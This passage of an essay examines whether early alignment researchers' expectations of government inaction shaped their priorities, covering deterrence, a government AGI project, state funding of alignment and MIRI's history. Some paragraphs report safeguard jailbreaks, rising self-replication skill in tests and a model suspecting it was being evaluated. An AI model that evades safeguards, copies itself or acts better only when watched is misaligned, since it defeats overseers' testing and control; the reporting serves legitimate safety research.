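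Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. They add that the incentive to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it. This is a good defence of the plan's advice on communication and inspections, but a weaker one of the claim that deterrence will hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the arrangement works only if the important officials already believe in it, and that better algorithms and hardware will probably make it temporary.

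Attacks in 2026 tested one part of the argument and showed that data centres are vulnerable, even to a country much weaker than China. In March, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later, the company announced that it could not restore customers' data in Bahrain, or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

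No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI project because it feared superintelligence. Iran's attacks on AI data centers are weak evidence for deterrence, because Iran was already at war with the US and was not trying to halt a bid for superintelligence. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that Iran said it attacked because Amazon supported the US military's use of AI. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) presents the attacks as a way to inflict economic pain. Amazon had committed $220 billion to new infrastructure for 2026.

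Some of the RAND critics have since proposed less confrontational alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and reassurance between the powers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States better able to withstand whatever a rival's AI does, without trying to change the pace of AI development. The second plan is easier for a government to adopt because it requires no agreement with anyone. But it offers little protection from a misaligned superintelligence, which might do too much damage for even a resilient country to recover.

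### A government AGI project

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the development of superintelligence. He argued that no start-up could handle it and that the government would not let one try. He expected officials to become alarmed as AI improved, and to worry most about China stealing the results. They would then bring the leading companies' researchers into one secure national project, perhaps under contracts like those the government has with aircraft makers, without formally nationalising the companies.

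His dates allow a comparison with events.

| Forecast | Date he gave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters that use about a gigawatt of power | About 2026 | Companies were building data centres of this size |
| Serious alarm in Washington | 2026 or 2027 | Began in April 2026, mainly over hacking |
| AGI | By 2027 | Not yet due |
| A government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due; companies still ran all the leading projects |
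| Superintelligence | About a year after AGI | Not yet due |

His predictions have held up well so far, especially given that many officials still thought of AI as a chatbot when he made them. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Trump's order for the Genesis Mission also compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project, but left the companies in charge of their models. By mid-2026 the director of the NSA was classifying models, and the Pentagon was putting them on secret networks. These steps could mean that the government is moving towards control or that it wants a good supplier.

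If Aschenbrenner is right, a lot of research on regulating companies will soon be out of date, and alignment researchers should ask how a military project would decide that a model was safe. He thought a comfortable American lead would help, since the project could give up some of that lead to work on alignment. This is close to Greenblatt's Plan B, and it works only if officials who have just won a race are willing to slow down.

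Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in "The Manhattan Trap". As the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarises it, a race to superintelligence would increase the risk of a war between great powers, a loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They mainly argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it. If superintelligence brings total dominance, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States gets it. If superintelligence is that powerful, a rushed version is very dangerous to its makers. And if the project succeeds, a few officials will hold more power than any constitution was designed to check.

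They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, like Miller's two militaries when both think haste is very dangerous. Ways to verify an agreement are then very valuable, because they remove the main reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI on similar grounds. They argued that a huge secret complex would be visible from space, so China would know exactly what to attack.

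Both the forecast and the reply depend on governments believing that superintelligence will decide who dominates the world. The American government did not act as if it believed this when it let Nvidia sell better chips to China for a share of the revenue. A country that expected those chips to determine its survival would hardly have sold them at any price. The government acted more like it was in an important commercial and military competition, and neither theory explains much about how countries behave in one.

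### Governments as funders and testers

Britain pays for alignment research, which the early alignment researchers did not plan for. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and some would also get computing time. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and it had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

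That is roughly five times what the whole field spent in 2016. The fund also supports basic theory, including work that draws on mathematics and economics, the kind of research MIRI once thought only private donors would pay for. The institute's own alignment team has studied debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer so that a less capable judge can spot the flaws. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, proposed the method with Christiano and Amodei when all three worked at OpenAI. Part of the fund's money comes from the companies whose models the institute tests, so the fund is not fully independent of them.

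In December 2025 the institute reported results that matter for alignment, drawn from two years of testing more than thirty models. Its staff had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, but the safeguards were improving. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to extract forbidden biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. On simplified tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers, the models' success rate rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

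In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, so good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Many rules that governments have adopted or proposed depend on testing, and making it compulsory in every state would not solve this problem.

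The American counterpart has had less money and a less settled purpose. Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and redirected it towards national security and American competitiveness. That September the center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. This work was useful, but it compared a rival's products with America's own. The center has done much more model testing than funding of alignment research.

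Of all the ways researchers have counted on states to act, funding alignment research has the most support in the record. It is also the cheapest, since a government can fund this work without slowing any company, and £27 million is a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre.

### States that notice and act badly

People who stop assuming that states will stay passive can make the opposite mistake and assume that a government will act well once it understands what is coming. Futerman has described the danger as an "AGI awakeness valley of doom". A government that knows little about AGI may still restrain AI for ordinary reasons, such as jobs, privacy or child safety, and one that fully understands the danger may agree to stop. A government between these two stages understands how powerful AGI would be but not how hard it would be to control, so it races to build AGI before a rival does.

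In that middle state, "existential threat" comes to mean China. Worries about unemployment look petty, and anyone who proposes a pause seems to be helping the enemy. Officials might still hold back if they were convinced that nobody could win the race safely, but Futerman considers this a fragile hope. A government might decide to race after all if it believed that its own data centres were safe from sabotage or that its rival had hidden data centres.

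The history of nuclear weapons includes both failures and successes in reaching agreement between states. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew how destructive the bomb was, but they did not trust each other enough to agree. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences for reasons of national security. By then neither could hope to destroy the other's arsenal, which made restraint less risky.

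Invented numbers can illustrate what the valley means for a campaign to alert officials. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 40 per cent with an unaware government, 20 per cent with a half-aware one and 70 per cent with a fully aware one. If the campaign leaves officials fully aware with probability *p* and half aware otherwise, the chance of avoiding catastrophe becomes 20 + 50*p* per cent. The campaign therefore helps only if *p* is above 40 per cent. Anyone who starts such a campaign should care at least as much about what officials will conclude as about whether they will listen.

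Futerman admits that "awake" covers several things. In the United States in 2026, parts of the government talked about a race with China, which fits the valley. But voters kept rejecting data centres, and members of both parties sponsored a bill that would let officials slow a company's progress. Different parts of a country can be awake in different ways, and ordinary objections to AI can survive alongside a security competition, at least while the competition is mild.

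Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, thought his colleagues had neglected the question of whether governments would control AGI. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* he was puzzled that so few analyses of AGI included government control or military use, and wondered whether people were keeping quiet to avoid giving officials ideas. By March 2025, when he published *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, he had met many alignment researchers who were certain governments would not intervene in time, and others who were equally certain they would.

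Herd expected security officials to understand AGI before politicians did. He thought they would not need to nationalise anything, because a couple of officials could visit each company, ask politely to follow its progress, and mention the laws on exporting military technology. Some readers doubted that governments were still more powerful than technology companies. One suggested that the companies could influence elections by changing what voters see online. Herd replied that this might apply to Google and Meta, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not control media.

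He did not know whether government control would be good. It would leave fewer projects, which would give reckless companies and malicious groups fewer chances to cause a disaster, and he thought governments were usually more patient than corporations. It could also put enormous power in a few hands, and replace a race between companies with a race between states that have fought wars. He wanted people to weigh these benefits and risks before trying to speed up or slow down government involvement.

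Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export law, much as Herd had expected, though for reasons unrelated to alignment.

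## Whether the belief caused the priorities

The researchers Seth Herd had met all worked on alignment, but they disagreed about whether governments would step in. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which the founders chose private technical work because they expected states to stay passive. If that account is right, researchers should have given the belief as a reason when they chose their priorities, they should have changed those priorities when their expectations changed, and those who expected states to act should have chosen different work.

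### Reasons given at the time

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) contains an early and detailed argument about government. It compared three policies: regulation; "relinquishment", or giving up the technology, as Bill Joy had proposed; and "selective support", or speeding up whichever technology one preferred. Yudkowsky expected Congress to require something like Isaac Asimov's unbreakable laws of robotics, because absolute rules sound reassuring. He also thought no court could check what mattered, pointing out that a law can make programmers write code that looks modular without making them understand modular design.

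Relinquishment would need far more unity than the world's countries had. Meanwhile, cheaper computers would bring AI within reach of uncooperative states, then smaller groups, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". Selective support, like the local strategies he later recommended, could start without political power.

From the start, Yudkowsky feared that a frightened public would push politicians into adopting and carrying out bad rules, which wasn't quite the passivity assumption. The founders set up their institute in 2000 to build AI as fast as possible, before they thought it was dangerous. A belief about how states would handle the danger therefore can't explain that choice, though it may have given them a reason to keep building after they saw the danger.

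In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked the 2001 position. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers belonging to wealthy organisations, and that a researcher's $5,000 desktop would not be enough. He argued that only a broad public movement could make those organisations protect everybody's interests, and that the movement would need a government agency to monitor AI development.

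In his reply, Yudkowsky (2003) listed six assumptions behind this proposal and rejected them all because he had "a different model of AI". For example, Hibbard's plan assumed that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe, and that AI would improve gradually across many projects, whereas Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself very suddenly. He added that he himself could not write guidelines that would protect a project whose researchers didn't understand enough to write them. In his view, even an alert and competent government would have had no useful rules to enforce.

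His low expectations of states thus came largely from his beliefs about AI. If takeoff is sudden, governments will act too late and a small technical team can decide the outcome. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff will therefore tend to distrust policy and favour technical work, even if neither attitude causes the other.

Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make a good outcome more likely. Hibbard answered that he was arguing from the danger of having no regulation and didn't claim to know exactly how to regulate. He later drafted a rule when the institute asked for one. Hibbard's forecast about expensive computers has held up much better than the lone-hacker scenario. But Yudkowsky's challenge was fair, and it is still only partly answered, because the bills of December 2026 contain enforceable rules but nobody knows whether those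 rules would make a superintelligence safe.

The most direct evidence is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), a transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Karnofsky observed that governments had often taken control of dangerous technologies, and thought powerful people would readily support caution about anything with military uses. Yudkowsky said that Albert Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb had persuaded President Roosevelt to pay attention, but that he would not expect a president to respond like that now.

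Yudkowsky then ranked several dangers from easiest to hardest for people to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He put the limit of what officials could understand somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. Amodei replied that DARPA had once declined to fund some synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and that its staff had been more worried than he thought justified.

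This shows that low expectations of government were part of Yudkowsky's thinking at the time. But MIRI had chosen mathematics months before the meeting, and he discussed officials only after Karnofsky brought them up. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, gave mostly different reasons. He thought some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build safe systems, that technical problems attracted more brilliant people and more academic interest, and that other groups had taken over MIRI's earlier work. He also said that nobody else would make the technical progress, but he wasn't referring to governments in particular.

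### Whether priorities changed with expectations

MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 fails the second test, because nothing suggests that its opinion of governments had recently changed. Its turn to policy ten years later does much better. MIRI began cutting its alignment programme in late 2020, then spent about two years looking for another plan. If losing hope in alignment had been enough to make it turn to policy, it could have done so in 2021. But in September 2021 Yudkowsky was still saying that a handful of major governments could do nothing to prevent disaster.

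MIRI turned to policy only in 2023, once officials and the public had begun to respond. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) admitted that persuading governments to shut down frontier development would not be easy but called it the most viable path. The two-year delay is the best evidence that the belief had been holding policy work back, but it is a single case, and the delay may simply reflect how long an organisation takes to abandon long-standing work.

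Across the whole field, non-technical staff also grew much faster than technical staff between 2022 and 2025, even excluding the EU's AI Office. But the same events that raised expectations of states also created policy jobs, so the figures don't show how many people changed their minds and how many could finally be paid for work they already favoured.

### People who expected states to act

For the third test, the table compares five people's expectations about states with the work each person did. The last column gives their training or earlier occupation. The expectations of Christiano, Muehlhauser and Dai date from when *Elites and AI* collected such opinions.

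| Person | Expectation of states | Main work | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Unworkable rules (2001); too little understanding of AI (2013) | Friendly AI and its mathematics; public campaigning since 2023 | Self-taught AI theory |
| Christiano | Growing concern, well in advance | Alignment methods that companies could afford; US AI Safety Institute from 2024 | Theoretical computer science |
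| Muehlhauser | Awareness, but a failure to coordinate | Led MIRI into mathematics; later funded AI governance at Open Philanthropy | Writing and management |
| Dafoe | Growing involvement | AI governance | Political science |
| Dai | A scramble that starts too late | Decision theory and philosophy; arguments for delaying AI | Cryptography |

Only Yudkowsky and Dafoe clearly fit the simple version, in which pessimists about states do technical work and optimists do policy. Dai was as pessimistic about states as Yudkowsky but opposed the private project, and wanted a delay that probably only governments could enforce. Muehlhauser changed employers, moving from a technical institute to funding policy, but there is no record that he changed his mind about states. Background predicts a person's work better than their expectations do, at least for Dafoe, Christiano and Yudkowsky, though five prominent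 writers are not a representative sample.

Christiano is the most important exception, because he expected governments to respond and spent most of his career on technical research anyway. Similarly, Amodei told Yudkowsky in 2013 that officials do take unlikely dangers seriously, and then did technical research and founded an AI company. Hibbard wanted regulation more than any of them, but also wrote a book about how to design safe AI.

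These choices are consistent, because a law can only require methods that exist. Expecting states to act can make technical work more attractive, since regulators may force reluctant companies to adopt the results. That expectation also affects which technical work looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap safety method has a 10 per cent chance of working and a costly one has a 30 per cent chance, and that each is useful only if companies adopt it.

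| Method | Chance that it works | Adoption without a law | Chance of success without a law | Adoption with a law | Chance of success with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 8 per cent | 95 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| Costly | 30 per cent | 5 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 70 per cent | 21 per cent |

The cheap method is more than five times as promising as the costly one if there is no law, but the costly method is about twice as promising if there is a law. Two researchers could therefore agree that alignment was the right field but disagree about what to work on because they expected different things from legislators. The belief probably influenced how cheap or powerful researchers thought a solution had to be more than it influenced anyone's decision to become an alignment researcher.

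### Other explanations

Confidence that a small group could solve the technical problem is the strongest rival explanation. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected even a hurried project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly. If safety adds so little work, persuading or outdoing other developers looks much easier than changing the law. By 2013 he was far more pessimistic and described the problem as immensely hard, but he still thought people should attack it directly. MIRI began to leave technical research when hope of solving the problem this way faded, as this explanation predicts. It explains less well why MIRI then went two years without turning to governments.

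Skills and tastes also mattered. The founders had wanted to build AI before they worried about it, and at the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky explained frankly how MIRI picked its problems. One of its best-known topics was the "Löbian obstacle", a result in logic that makes it hard for an AI to prove that a successor which reasons as it does can be trusted. Yudkowsky said the obstacle might be irrelevant to real AI, but he valued it because it was a crisp mathematical problem that other people could start on. Government offered no comparable problem that a talented mathematician could take up in their spare time.

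Distrust of government is harder to separate from the passivity assumption, but the two predict different behaviour. Someone who only expects officials to ignore AI loses little by asking them for help, while someone who distrusts them will want to keep them away. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis urged the US government to support research on friendly AI, with panels of scientists choosing the projects as they do for medical grants. He preferred this to regulation. According to the encyclopaedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, McGinnis contrasted his plan with the approach of MIRI, which generally aimed to avoid government involvement. That aim looks more like distrust than an expectation of indifference, though McGinnis was describing MIRI from outside.

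Hibbard went further and accused the institute of contempt for democracy and for ordinary people, but he did so during a heated argument, so the accusation is weak evidence about motives. Readers of Barnett's 2023 essay suggested a milder explanation, that the early community had libertarian leanings and a norm against discussing politics. The norm took its name from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics Is the Mind-Killer", in which he advised people who teach reasoning to avoid needless political examples because readers start defending their own side. He did not tell anyone to stay away from legislatures, but a community that avoids discussing politics will probably attract few people who are good at it.

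The founders also had little standing with officials, and Yudkowsky knew it. In 2013 he thought that politicians might fund a large AI project if people they recognised as leaders in AI jointly called for one as a defence against terrorism. He was less sure that anyone could explain friendly AI to them. In 2023, recognised leaders did jointly warn of extinction, and officials listened. Part of the apparent belief about states may therefore have been an accurate belief about whom states would listen to.

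Legal limits on lobbying do little to explain MIRI's priorities. An American charity that chooses to use a formula Congress passed in 1976 may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and 15 per cent of its next $500,000, so a charity with a budget of $1 million could spend $175,000 a year, enough for a full-time lobbyist. Publishing research and briefing officials on a risk in general terms usually don't count as lobbying. The law might have stopped MIRI from becoming mainly a campaign group, but MIRI could legally have done far more policy work than it did.

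Funders' preferences explain the field's later priorities better than its early ones. Karnofsky opened the 2013 meeting by saying that he often complained with Amodei and Steinhardt about MIRI's bad strategy. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with academics who worked on AI, but it kept focusing on mathematics. After 2015, Open Philanthropy paid for much of the field, and its giving to technical safety had grown greatly by 2017, two years before its large grant to CSET. A graduate looking for a job in 2017 would have found more openings in technical work, whatever they thought of governments.

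### Influence in the other direction

The priorities may also have strengthened the belief, because people who avoid officials have few chances to find out that they are wrong about them. In a small example, Amodei's remark about DARPA corrected Yudkowsky's guess with a story about what an agency had actually done. MIRI's surprise at its reception in 2023 is a larger example. There had been an earlier opportunity to learn by 2003, when a congressional committee had heard testimony on a subject close enough to AI for Yudkowsky's mailing list to argue about it. Hibbard noticed that some members of the list resented the prospect of regulation.

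Some people in the field did engage with policymakers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that worked for years behind closed doors with researchers, executives and the policymakers it could reach directly, and left out the public. If those contacts influenced policy, the field itself helped make the passivity assumption false.

Barnett doubted that people worried about AI risk had much influence on the official activity in 2023. He thought its timing strongly suggested that impressive language models had prompted it without any special push. He was surely right about the timing. Alignment researchers had been publishing warnings for two decades, but governments held their first AI safety summit within a year of ChatGPT's release.

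But language models don't explain why officials worried about losing control of AI in particular. Without outside influence, regulators tend to notice harms they already deal with. These were privacy in Italy, politics in China, and hacking in the United States. The 2023 statement that made extinction a respectable subject, by contrast, came from the Center for AI Safety, one of the field's charities. Britain put Christiano on the advisory board of the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and an evaluation team from Christiano's research centre. In October 2023 Politico reported that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy was paying for AI staff in congressional offices. The field had considerable influence over which AI risks some governments noticed, though little over when they began paying attention.

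The models and the field were also, in one respect, less separate than Barnett's distinction suggests. ChatGPT was easy to use partly because OpenAI had trained it on people's ratings of its answers, a method that Christiano, Amodei and colleagues had developed in 2017 as alignment research. Technical work meant to make AI safer thus contributed to the product that finally got governments' attention, though nobody seems to have planned this.

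### Gaps in the record

The documents overrepresent people who liked to argue in public, and the topics their opponents raised. In his 2021 published conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky regretted letting the audience for his debate with Hanson influence him. He thought that if he had been arguing with somebody who expected faster progress, he might have concentrated on that instead. His writing on governments may be thin because few people besides Hibbard and Karnofsky pressed him on the subject.

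A story's premise is also poor evidence of what its writer believes. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, describes futures in which the world does little to prepare for AI. But he was imagining ways for things to go wrong, and in 2013 he had argued that governments respond to dangerous technologies. Other writers may likewise have left governments out of such scenarios to keep the plot simple.

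The evidence leaves out people who never joined the field. Someone who expected governments to handle AI well in 2005 had little reason to leave another career to work on alignment. The early field would therefore have been full of people who were pessimistic about governments, even if that belief had never changed what any of them worked on. Measuring the effect properly would have required surveying a broad group of scientists every few years about what they expected from governments and what they were working on. Nobody seems to have done this before 2023, and people surveyed now already know how governments reacted.
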